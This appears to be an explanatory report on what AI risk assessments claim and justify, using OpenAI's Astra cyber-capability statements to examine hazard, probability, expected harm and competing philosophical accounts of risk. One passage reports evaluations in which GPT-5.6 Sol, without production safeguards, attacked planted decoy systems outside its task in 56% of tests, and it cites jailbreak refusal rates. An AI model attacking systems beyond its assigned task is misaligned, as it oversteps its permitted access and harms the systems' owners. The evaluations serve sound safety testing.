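# What AI risk assessments mean and what they justify

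## What a statement of AI risk contains

In an AI risk assessment, a developer, a regulator or an outside group identifies the harms an AI system could cause and estimates how likely and how severe they are. Developers use the assessment to decide whether to continue training a model, who should have access to it and what safeguards it needs. Governments use it to decide what to regulate. This report deals mainly with assessments of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Several companies that build these models publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out which risks the company assesses and what it does at each level of risk.

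The vocabulary of AI risk comes from engineering and product safety, and it does not fit perfectly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and suit narrower systems. A statement about the risk of a lift can leave out the setting because readers already know how lifts are used. A frontier model may write software for a bank and advise a teenager on the same day, so a statement about its risk has to specify the setting.

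On 7 August 2026 OpenAI made such a statement about Astra, a model it had not yet released. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had concluded from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is one of two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in the company's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards and stands in for a level of risk. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit, without human help, zero-day flaws (those the software's makers do not yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It also reaches Critical if, given a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from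 start to finish.

"Cannot rule out" is a weak claim because it describes the evidence and leaves the model's actual ability open. It would be true if Astra had the ability and the tests had begun to reveal it, or if Astra fell short and the tests were too rough to tell. It would even be true of a model that nobody had tested. The statement was informative because it contrasted Astra with earlier models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had tested and placed at High. OpenAI then strengthened the wording. On 18 August, it wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that "we now believe Astra meets" it, the only one of the three wordings that commits the company to a claim about the model.

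It is harder to say what the August statement justified. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that has reached Critical in cybersecurity until the company has specified adequate safeguards. If OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical, the framework requires extra protection during development, and if a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, it requires early work on safeguards. "Cannot rule out" is weaker than any of these conditions. OpenAI nevertheless tightened its security and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Whether that was too much or too little for such a weak claim depends on how bad an error in either direction would be, and the claim contains no information about that.

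### The parts of a risk statement

A full statement of AI risk specifies what poses the risk (a model, a product built on it, a particular release, or a user equipped with it), the safeguards in place, the harm, who suffers it, the period, the baseline for comparison, the probability, and the assessor's confidence in that probability. OpenAI's statement left out most of these details.

| Part | OpenAI's statement of 7 August 2026 |
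|---|---|
| Bearer | Astra, an unreleased model |
| Safeguards | None counted; the threshold concerns what the model is able to do |
| Harm | Not named; the framework aims at "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage |
| Who suffers it | Not named |
| Period | None |
| Baseline | None; the framework as a whole tracks outcomes out of reach with earlier tools, for example those of 2021 |
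| Probability | None |
| Confidence | "Cannot rule out", on preliminary tests |

The sentence "this model is dangerous" leaves every row blank, so two people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it is true. In tests that OpenAI described in September, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and chained them together until it could run commands on the host computer. On OpenAI's own evidence, then, the model is dangerous when it has the right tools and access. But the published benchmark results came from the wider access that OpenAI reserves for defensive security work, which ordinary customers don't have. On a set of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the product has filters and monitoring in addition to the refusals. "An ordinary customer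 can use this product to break into a hospital" is therefore a separate claim that needs its own evidence, and it may be false even if the claim about the model is true.

"Dangerous" might also refer to what a model does unprompted. OpenAI gave both models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted decoys nearby, to see whether they would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In this sense Astra was less dangerous despite being more capable, though a simulated test differs from ordinary use.

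A statement of AI risk needs to specify the size of the harm as well as its kind. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts among severe harms a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage or losses. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would meet that threshold but fall well short of the thousands in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. A model able to cause such an attack, and nothing worse, would be severely dangerous under only one of the company's two definitions.

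How much hangs on the period, and on whose harm counts, is easiest to see with numbers. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, observe that the same system can look low-risk or high-risk depending on the event whose probability the assessor measures. Suppose that one conversation in a million with a chatbot seriously harms the user, that people hold ten million conversations with it in a year, and that the harms are independent of one another. The chance that a given conversation does harm is 0.000001. The chance that at least one does harm during the year is

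1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 0.99995,

and the expected number of harmful conversations is ten. "This conversation is dangerous" is false, and "this product will seriously harm somebody this year" is almost certainly true. Now suppose that all ten harms fall on users in a mental-health crisis, who account for one conversation in a hundred. Their rate is one in ten thousand, a hundred times the average, and a statement about the average user hides it.

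Changing the baseline can reverse a risk assessment's conclusion even when the model stays the same. Under OpenAI's High threshold for biology, the test is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. A model could easily meet that threshold and still add almost nothing to what other models already on the market offer. Comparing a model with 2021 tools helps show how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. Comparing it with current models gives the marginal risk of one more release, where marginal risk means the risk a model adds to a stated baseline. If every developer made only the comparison with current models, each could truthfully report a small addition while the total risk climbed.

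When a harm is rare, the same probability estimate can deserve very different levels of confidence. Suppose a system causes no harm in a thousand trials. An assessor who uses the observed frequency reports a probability of zero. One who starts with every probability equally likely and updates on the trials gets 1 in 1,002. A cautious assessor who takes the upper end of a 95% confidence interval gets about 0.3%. With only ten harmless trials, the observed frequency is still zero, but the cautious figure rises to about 26%. Gasiola and colleagues argue that this allows "risk hacking": a company that reports observed frequencies has a reason to collect little data, since harms it has not observed count as impossible. A probability reported without the amount of evidence behind it is therefore hard to use, even when the arithmetic is correct.

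### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard definitions come from ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that draft most technical standards for products. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, explains how to address safety when writing those standards. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm".

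The probability has parts of its own. It depends on exposure to the hazard, on whether a hazardous event then occurs, and on the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. In a simple case these multiply:

P(harm) = P(exposure) × P(event, given exposure) × P(harm not averted, given the event).

The figures in this example are invented for a model like Astra. If a criminal group has a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards in a year, a 20% chance of then mounting a working attack on a power company, and the defenders have a 30% chance of failing to contain that attack, the probability of harm by this route is 0.6% a year. Better screening of customers could halve the first probability, and faster repair of flaws could halve the second. Either would halve the risk without changing the model's capabilities. On an isolated machine that no attacker can reach and the model cannot escape, the model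 is still the same hazard but carries almost no risk of this kind. The risk that remains after such measures is the residual risk.

Writers on AI often use the terms hazard, risk and threat interchangeably, according to *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026), although each has its own meaning in the field it comes from. Ordinary language can also blur the distinction. The French word *risque* covers both risk and the source of harm, which in English is the hazard, according to a note in the entry for *risk* (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary. OpenAI's August statement concerned a hazard, but a newspaper reader could understandably mistake it for an estimate of risk.

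The Guide's definition has travelled widely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces many international standards back to it, and the European Union's AI Act defines risk in nearly the same words. It leaves open how to combine the two quantities. The usual method is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the products:

expected harm = Σ P(E) × s(E),

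where E runs over the possible harms, P(E) is the probability of each and s(E) its severity. A 30% chance of a loss of 1,000 and a 70% chance of no loss come to 300. Not every developer stops at two factors. One safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also scores how easily people can detect or control a hazard, and arrives at a number between 1 and 64. Finance and some other fields mean something different by "risk" altogether.

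The Guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, given the current values of society. A product that is safe in this sense still carries risk. ISO/IEC advise drafters to avoid the adjective "safe" where they can, because the public tends to hear it as a promise that nothing will go wrong. They also prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet". A developer who calls a model safe has estimated its risk and judged that risk tolerable, so a reader can accept the estimate but reject the judgement.

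### From estimate to decision

Most standards divide risk management into similar stages, which Ziosi and colleagues list as planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. In the planning stage, an organisation decides what it is assessing and how much risk it would accept. It does this early so that the result does not influence the criteria, but in practice the criteria can still change. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI said it expected to revise the document before any model reached Critical. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in mid-August that the revision was under way, with Astra already close to that threshold.

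Identification means listing the sources of harm and the events that could follow from them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how to argue that frontier models are safe, finds no clear answer to which hazardous events an assessment should cover. Omissions at this stage are easy to miss later. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 because persuasion risks did not fit its definition of severe harm, so a clean result under the framework is not evidence that a model's persuasion is harmless.

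Analysis produces an estimate of likelihood and consequences, and in evaluation the assessor compares that estimate with the criteria. If the risk is too high, the developer mitigates it and estimates it again, repeating this until the risk is tolerable or the project stops. Someone must then decide whether the risk may be taken. The Guide uses "risk assessment" to mean both analysis and evaluation. In a narrower and more useful sense, the term covers only the estimate, and the judgement that the risk may be taken is called risk acceptance.

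OpenAI's framework changes the usual order. The company first compares a model's ability with a capability threshold, which differs from a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It considers the likelihood of severe harm later, when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. This order is practical because a model's ability is easier to test than criminals' future conduct is to predict. It also means that the company assigns a headline rating of "Critical" before it considers the probability of harm.

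Three questions about any risk assessment need separate answers: what it claims, what evidence supports the claim, and what action follows. With Astra, the answers changed at different times and in different directions. Between 7 August and 1 September, the claim strengthened from "cannot rule out" to "meets". OpenAI also gathered more evidence. Astra had a perfect score on a public test of exploit-writing, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and added the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system. Although the claim was now stronger, the action went from a pause to an announcement that release was near.

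This is consistent, because by September OpenAI was also claiming that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". A reader who doubts that Astra should have been released has to challenge that claim, or the standard of sufficiency behind it, and gains little by disputing the rating. The August warning had not implied that OpenAI would withhold the model. Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, which carries the warning, also quotes Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, as saying that OpenAI was working to make Astra generally available. In November the company gave a later model, GPT-6 Cyber, the same Critical rating and, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, released it only to a small group of vetted customers.

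## What "risk" and "dangerous" mean

People who disagree about an AI risk may mean different things by "risk". The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Risk* (Hansson 2022) lists five senses common across disciplines. "Risk" can mean an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, or the expected harm. In the fifth sense, from decision theory, someone decides "under risk" if they know the probabilities, like a gambler with fair dice, and "under uncertainty" if they don't.

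*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives an AI example for every sense except the one from decision theory. In a warning that power-seeking AI is a risk to humanity, "risk" means an unwanted event. In "insufficient testing is a risk", it means a cause, and in "the risk of a wrong answer is about 5%", it means a probability. The paper's example of expected harm is a language model that gives incorrect medical advice 1% of the time. Multiplying that by an average liability claim of $500,000 gives $5,000 per consultation. This figure assumes that every wrong answer leads to a claim. If only one in a hundred did, the expected cost would be $50.

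Switching between senses of "risk" produces bad arguments. "Astra is a cyber risk" is true if it means that the model could cause an attack. It doesn't follow that the cyber risk is high, which is a claim about probability or expected harm. Conceptual argument can expose this mistake and show what a definition leaves out, but to judge how likely an attack is, an assessor needs evidence about the model, the people who use it and the defences they would meet.

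### Scenarios, probabilities and expected harm

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a definition that keeps probability and severity apart. In their view a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x, and the risk is the whole set:

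R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (sₙ, pₙ, xₙ)}.

If the analyst drops the probabilities and keeps only the pairs of scenario and consequence, what remains is the hazard.

Expected harm reduces this set to one number, and very different sets can give the same number. An accident that kills 10 people with a yearly probability of 0.1 and one that kills 10,000 people with a yearly probability of 0.0001 both have an expected toll of one death per year. If the years are independent, the chance of seeing the smaller accident at least once in 50 years is 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. For the larger accident it is about 0.5%. A society could learn from its own records how often the smaller accident happens and prepare for the next one, but it would probably have no record of the larger accident before the first one killed 10,000 people.

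Kaplan and Garrick called the formula "probability times consequence" misleading because it equates cases like these. They preferred a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. For an activity that could lead to either accident but not both, the curve gives a probability of 0.1001 for at least 10 deaths and 0.0001 for at least 10,000. A reader can calculate the expected toll of two deaths from the curve, but can't work out the curve from the toll. They thought a full statement of risk needs a family of curves, because the analyst is also uncertain about the curve itself.

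Expected harm is easier to defend as a guide to decisions than as a definition of risk. Someone who faces many independent risks of moderate size, and always picks the option with the lower expected harm, will probably suffer less in total than someone who follows another rule. This defence weakens when one loss is so large that later successes could not make up for it. Whether 10,000 deaths at once are worse than 10,000 separate deaths is also a moral question, which a definition of risk shouldn't settle in advance.

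The technical sense of "risk" also differs from the ordinary one. In *Varieties of Risk*, Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020) compare the possibility that a plane crashes with the possibility that a passenger sits next to an irritating person. The crash is so much worse that its expected harm is plausibly greater. Yet it would be misleading to tell the passenger that there is a greater risk of a crash than of an irritating neighbour.

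Averages also hide how much an outcome varies. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI tools that screen job applicants. A traditional legal standard treats the result as unfair if the tool selects any group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Two tools with an average ratio of 0.85 both look acceptable, but the one whose ratio varies more is more likely to fall below 0.8. At an average of 0.75, more variation instead makes an unfair result less likely. The fairness evaluations of hiring tools that Wilson and colleagues reviewed gave no estimate of variability 75% of the time, so readers could not tell such cases apart.

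A set of triplets is only as good as its list of scenarios. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, an American analysis of nuclear accidents, objected that no list is ever complete and that the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reply that analysts can add a category for all other scenarios and estimate its probability, using the fact that none of them has happened yet. They add that every alternative to building reactors has the same gap in its list of scenarios, so the gap can't count against reactors alone. But that argument assumes the gap is about equally large on both sides, and releasing a new kind of AI model may open up far more unknown scenarios than holding it back. Years later, in a paper on the website of IAPSAM, an association for probabilistic safety assessment, Garrick wrote that incompleteness still stood out above all other criticisms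 of quantitative risk analysis.

The list may leave out harms that arise from a combination of smaller ones. Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions from AI, such as economic dislocation and loss of trust in institutions, weaken a society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse. An analyst who scores each disruption separately could judge them all tolerable and miss the collapse, so the list would need a separate entry for their combined effect.

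### Risk as how easily harm could happen

In *In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (2022), the philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that a risk is high when little in the world would have to change for the harm to occur. He rejects the idea that the level of risk is a matter of probability. Philosophers describe this with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one, and Pritchard measures the distance by "how much needs to change in the actual world" to reach the event (quoted in *Three conceptions of risk*). In an example from The Philosophers' Magazine, an old car that is always on the brink of failing could easily break down today, because only one worn part has to give way.

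Unlikely events are usually also remote, meaning that a great deal would have to be different for them to happen. Pritchard winning Olympic gold in the 100 metres is both unlikely and remote. Lotteries are an exception, and Pritchard imagines a compulsory one whose "winner" suffers a gruesome death. Each player's chance of dying is tiny, but he holds that every player is at high risk because only a few balls would have to fall differently. He applies the same reasoning to a nuclear power station with a single safety system that rarely fails. Disaster there is unlikely but not remote, and a backup that starts when the first system fails makes it more remote.

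Pritchard first argued against the probabilistic account with two cases, retold by Ebert and colleagues. In each, a scientist has hidden a bomb in a populated area. The first bomb explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery, at odds of 14 million to one. The second explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, a weak football team beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are the same in both cases, but judges the lottery bomb clearly riskier.

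Ebert and colleagues suggest other reasons for that reaction. A lottery draw is easier to imagine than the chain of strange events, and people tend to think events are more likely when they are easy to imagine. People may also distrust the stipulated odds, and they would be right to. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a football result like the one in the story. If all three events were about that unlikely, and independent, the chance of the chain would be 1 in 125 billion. Ebert and colleagues also put Pritchard's original cases to 105 people. Respondents tended to prefer the bomb with the strange chain, but most judged the two risks equal. So preferring one bomb is weak evidence that someone thinks it is less risky.

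Hansson finds it far from clear how to define distance between possible worlds, and the deadly lottery shows why this matters. The fall of a few balls decides who dies, whether there are ten players or ten million. If distance depends only on the size of the change between worlds, each player runs the same risk in both lotteries, although the probability of death is a million times higher in the smaller one. Anyone choosing between the lotteries would be foolish to ignore that difference.

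A further difficulty for the modal account is that no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself, so whatever does happen was at maximum risk of happening. If a builder is about to drill into a wall that contains asbestos, the risk is at its maximum, however many clean samples the builder has taken. Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk, which depends on all the facts, from an assessment of risk relative to someone's information. The builder can make a sound assessment from the samples and still be mistaken about the actual risk. *An objection to the modal account of risk* (2023) expands on the difficulty, argues that it survives this reply, and asks whether risk is objective or varies with one's perspective.

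It is hard to say whether risk depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick recall a case in Los Angeles in which people put a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox. Beforehand, the man would have said that reaching into the mailbox was no risk, while anyone who knew about the snake would have called it very risky. Kaplan and Garrick conclude that risk is relative to the observer. Hansson's example suggests that it isn't. Someone who doesn't know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain, but there is no risk of poisoning because grass snakes have no poison. Kaplan and Garrick also say that a hole in the road poses less risk to a driver who knows about it. This fits Hansson's view better than their own, because it makes sense only if the ignorant driver runs a greater risk than he thinks.

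Wilson and colleagues take a middle position. They hold that risk exists in the world, but that any measurement of it depends on the circumstances and knowledge of whoever makes it. This view suits AI assessments. If Astra had turned out to lack the ability that OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026, there would have been no risk from that ability in Hansson's everyday sense. But that discovery wouldn't by itself show that the assessment was careless.

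### Risk as what could normally happen

Ebert and colleagues propose their own account of risk, the normalcy account. On this account, the risk of a harm is high if, given the evidence, the harm could come about in fairly normal circumstances, and low if it would take very abnormal ones. Normal events need not be frequent. One way to understand the term is that an event is abnormal to the extent that people would expect a special explanation for it. They wouldn't expect one for a particular set of lottery numbers, but they would if the weakest horse won by ten furlongs. The lottery bomb is therefore riskier on this account too. And since the ranking depends on evidence, unknown asbestos in a wall can't push the risk to its maximum.

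The normalcy account also fits a common way of reasoning that Ebert and colleagues call checklist reasoning. Someone worried about being late for work hears that the risk of a breakdown is low and the risk of a traffic jam is low, and concludes that the risk of being late is low. If risk is probability, this reasoning can fail, because small chances add up. If a harm can come about in a hundred independent ways, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 9.5%. The reasoning is valid on the normalcy account, because the most normal way of being late is either the most normal breakdown or the most normal jam, so the combined risk is no greater than the larger of the two. The modal account gives the same result, with closeness in place of normalcy.

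This supports both accounts as descriptions of how people think, but counts against using either to decide whether to release an AI model. Some regulators of health and environmental risks disregard any risk below a set level, which is close to checklist reasoning. Suppose a developer does the same with ten independent kinds of catastrophe, setting the limit at 1% and estimating each risk at 0.9%. Every risk is below the limit, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 8.6%. If extra routes to harm never raise the risk above that of the worst single route, the combined risk would be counted as only 0.9%. The normalcy account is also hard to apply to a new kind of model, since nobody has seen enough releases to know which failures would be normal.

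Ebert and colleagues are pluralists about risk. They favour keeping both the probabilistic and the normalcy conceptions, but find the modal conception ill-suited to the roles that a notion of risk has to play. Ebert (2026) takes the same position in a conference abstract that shares the article's title, *Varieties of Risk*. Pluralism helps explain why people who accept the same probability still disagree about a risk, but a developer can't use it to choose between the two conceptions when they conflict.

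### Two releases with the same probability of harm

Imagine a company that can release a model in two ways. The numbers are invented, and the harm, if it comes, is equally bad in both cases. In the single-setting release, one access setting keeps a dangerous function away from the public. In 1 release out of 10,000 an engineer makes an ordinary slip with that setting, and harm follows. In the layered release, harm requires three independent failures: the customer check passes a criminal (1/20), the filter misses the harmful request (1/20), and the monitoring team overlooks the misuse (1/25). The chance that all three coincide is

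1/20 × 1/20 × 1/25 = 1/10,000.

| Account of risk | Riskier release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Neither | Both have a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm |
| Expected harm | Neither | Probability and severity are both the same |
| Triplets | Neither, but the descriptions differ | The risk curves match, while the scenarios do not |
| Modal | Single-setting | One small slip is enough |
| Normalcy | Single-setting | A slip is ordinary, while three failures at once would call for an explanation |

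The modal ranking depends on why the safeguards would fail. Pritchard's lottery bomb explodes only if six separate numbers come up, yet he treats the explosion as a close possibility. If the three safeguards likewise fail by pure chance, their joint failure might be about as close as the engineer's slip. The layered release is safer on the modal account only if each failure would require a real change in the world, such as a more skilful criminal or an absent monitoring team.

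Even without considering possible worlds, there is a reason to prefer the layered release: it gives warning before harm occurs. At least one of its safeguards fails in about 13% of releases, and exactly two fail in 0.62%, which is 62 times as often as all three. A company that watches for these near misses has many chances to repair the system before anyone is harmed. The single-setting release gives no such warning because its first failure causes harm. The layered release is also easier to test. A few hundred trials can show whether a safeguard fails about one time in 20, but even 10,000 harmless trials of the single setting wouldn't firmly establish that its failure rate is as low as 1 in 10,000.

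These conclusions depend on the safeguards failing independently. Hansson describes three safety valves in one factory hall, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. A single fire or the same maintenance mistake could disable all three, so the chance that they all fail is higher than one in a billion. In the layered release, a rushed launch might weaken the customer check, the filter and the monitoring together. If a shared cause disables all three in just 1 release out of 1,000, the chance of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900. A single change would then be enough for disaster, so the modal account would no longer favour the layered release. The probabilistic account supports the same warning once the assessor stops multiplying the three probabilities as if the failures were independent.

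### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A probability of harm doesn't show whom the harm would reach or why they would suffer from it. *AI-Related Risk* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) separates these questions with a scheme from the study of natural disasters. In addition to the hazard, the scheme considers exposure, meaning the people and things the hazard could affect, and vulnerability, meaning how susceptible they are to it. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure includes the people and buildings nearby, and the vulnerability depends on things like shelters and evacuation plans. The scheme keeps the standard definition of risk and is meant to show where people can intervene. A government can't stop an eruption, but it can refuse building permits near the volcano. With technology, people can sometimes change the hazard itself, as several countries did by banning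 asbestos.

The component that matters most varies from one AI system to another. A system that diagnoses skin cancer is risky mainly because of the hazard, since a wrong diagnosis can kill. A recommender system, which picks videos or adverts, does little harm to most individuals, but its exposure is high because it reaches an enormous number of people. A social robot in a care home reaches few people and its mistakes are mostly breaches of social rules, so the concern is the residents' vulnerability. These three systems need different remedies, which a single "high-risk" label would hide.

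According to Zanotti and colleagues, there is no risk unless hazard, exposure and vulnerability are all present. A model on an isolated machine is a hazard without exposure, so calling it dangerous does not mean that it poses a risk. The same three philosophers seem less strict in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (2024), where they write that a high hazard seems to be enough for the label "high-risk", regardless of exposure and vulnerability. Their examples are systems that manage road traffic or that courts use to predict reoffending. The purpose of such a system determines who is exposed, such as the road users in the traffic example, whereas a general-purpose model has no specific purpose that would determine this.

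Zanotti and colleagues describe large language models as "multi-hazard systems" because the same model could produce a wrong diagnosis, a bad financial forecast or malicious software. Its developers can't list every use in advance. Even when they foresee a misuse, such as tricking the model into writing malware, it is unclear how they could estimate its probability before the model is widely used. Zanotti and colleagues recommend keeping such models out of critical settings and limiting the number of users at first. They admit that this strategy could miss risks that appear only when a whole society uses the system.

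Calling a model dangerous in itself because it has so many unforeseeable uses can be a reasonable precaution. But "dangerous" then means that the exposure is unknown, and a reader could easily think the risk had been found to be high.

### What the word "dangerous" adds

A rattlesnake in a sealed box is still dangerous. This suggests that "dangerous" describes a disposition, a property defined by what a thing would do under certain conditions. Similarly, a glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. Kaplan and Garrick treat hazards in a similar way. The ocean is a hazard whether or not anyone crosses it, but the risk of crossing it is large in a rowboat and small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*. On this reading, a model on a locked server can be dangerous, and testers can gather evidence of that without estimating how many criminals will ever gain access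 to it.

But the conditions need limits, since almost anything would do harm in some circumstances. A steel beam isn't fragile just because a heavy enough load would break it. A model that helps an attacker only after months of expert work is dangerous in a much weaker sense than one that helps a novice at the first request. Anyone who calls a model dangerous should therefore state how much skill, time and equipment it takes to cause the harm.

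Some dispositions also depend on a thing's surroundings. A key has the power to open a particular door only as long as the lock stays the same. A model's power to break into hospitals' computer systems depends on flaws in their software. If the hospitals repair those flaws, the model becomes less dangerous to them even though nobody has changed it. In the terms of Zanotti and colleagues, vulnerability has fallen. A danger rating can therefore become too high or too low when a model's surroundings change.

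Philosophers call a concept "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. "Cruel" is a standard example, since people use it to describe how someone acts and to condemn it. "Dangerous" is arguably thick too. Anyone who calls something dangerous has to count some outcome as a harm, and usually implies that the harm is likely enough to call for caution. Zanotti and colleagues treat risk as a normative and evaluative concept with a negative connotation, which uncertainty doesn't always have.

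The value judgment in calling something "dangerous" seems to lie mainly in setting the limit. Once the limit is fixed, applying it can be largely descriptive. Suppose "dangerous" means having at least a 1% chance per year of killing ten people. An assessor with no opinion about whether that is too much could still apply the definition. But someone had to choose the 1% and the ten deaths, and that choice expresses a view about what matters. Even a general who wants a weapon because it is dangerous values it for the harm it would do to the enemy. Whether an assessor also needs values to decide that the evidence is good enough is a separate question.

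If a developer and a critic both put the chance of ten deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year but disagree about how much risk is acceptable, more testing may not resolve their disagreement.

### What "AI safety" means

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, following the usual engineering definition of safety. He treats safety as a property of a whole system in its context, including the hardware, the staff and the institution. A diagnostic tool might be safe in a hospital where doctors have time to check its suggestions, but unsafe in one that uses it to make up for a shortage of doctors. This is a problem for general-purpose models because their developers often avoid specifying a context, and companies that build products on them often lack the access to the model and its training data needed to estimate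 the risk.

Whether a risk is "unacceptable" depends on who is judging it and what else they have to consider. Habli wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, to take part in that judgement. He goes further and calls risk a social construct, not an objective truth waiting to be calculated. People choose which harms to count and how much risk to accept, but how often a tool misses a tumour doesn't depend on those choices. Habli grants that risk has a measurable side.

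In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety as a field of research but don't specify when a system is safe. On their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They contrast this with two narrower conceptions they find in practice. One limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic risks from future systems, which marginalizes work on bias, privacy and misinformation. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes both philosophical work on the goals of advanced AI and proposals to license large training runs.

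The two philosophers ask which concept it would be best to have, and don't claim that researchers already use the term their way. They judge the candidates by how well each explains what unites the field and how much it helps to reduce harm. Their conception is broad, but it mostly excludes research on whether those who hold power through AI hold it legitimately and on how AI could help people to flourish.

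Habli is more cautious about what AI safety covers. Safety engineers traditionally start with physical injury and property damage, and have more recently added psychological and environmental harm. He notes that some writers now extend AI safety to discrimination, misinformation and threats to democracy. He leaves open whether these belong to AI safety or to responsible AI more broadly, but asks assessors to consider them either way. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety includes research that aims to reduce bias in a hiring tool.

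Whether the wider label reduces harm is partly an empirical question. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would affect which research gets priority and which experts policymakers listen to. That is plausible, but a wider label is also less informative. A company that reports spending $100 million on AI safety could have spent it on reducing offensive chatbot replies or on preventing pandemics. In any case, judging each effort on its merits, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, requires a more specific description than "safety". A company could also employ hundreds of people in AI safety, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define it, and still release a system that is unsafe by Habli's definition, because they classify research by its aim, while Habli judges a system by the risk that people actually face.

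## Whether a risk assessment can be free of value judgements

One well-known way to keep value judgements out of risk assessment is to have scientists estimate a risk and officials decide what to do about it. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, called for a clear distinction between these two steps in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, better known as the Red Book. Scientists assess whether a substance can cause harm, how the harm varies with the dose, how much of the substance people encounter, and how large the resulting risk is. Officials then weigh that estimate against costs, law and public concerns. The committee knew that assessors must choose between plausible assumptions where data are lacking, and it wanted agencies to write guidelines for those choices.

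AI developers have similar arrangements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published with a model for writing software, a Safety Advisory Group and the company's leaders review the results of capability tests. The resulting rating is hard to place on either side of the Red Book's line between risk assessment and risk management, because "High capability in cybersecurity" looks like a finding about the model but also determines which safeguards the company applies.

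### The argument from inductive risk

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't leave all value judgements to others. He thought the usual arguments for this were weak. Scientists use values when they choose a problem to study, but that choice comes before the research. They also have prejudices, but a good scientist tries to keep those out of the results.

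His own argument starts from the claim that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be, which is an ethical question. He concludes that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science.

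Rudner compared two hypotheses from industrial quality control, one that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and the other that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. A careful inspector would demand far more confidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill someone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had wanted to be that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had settled on that level of confidence.

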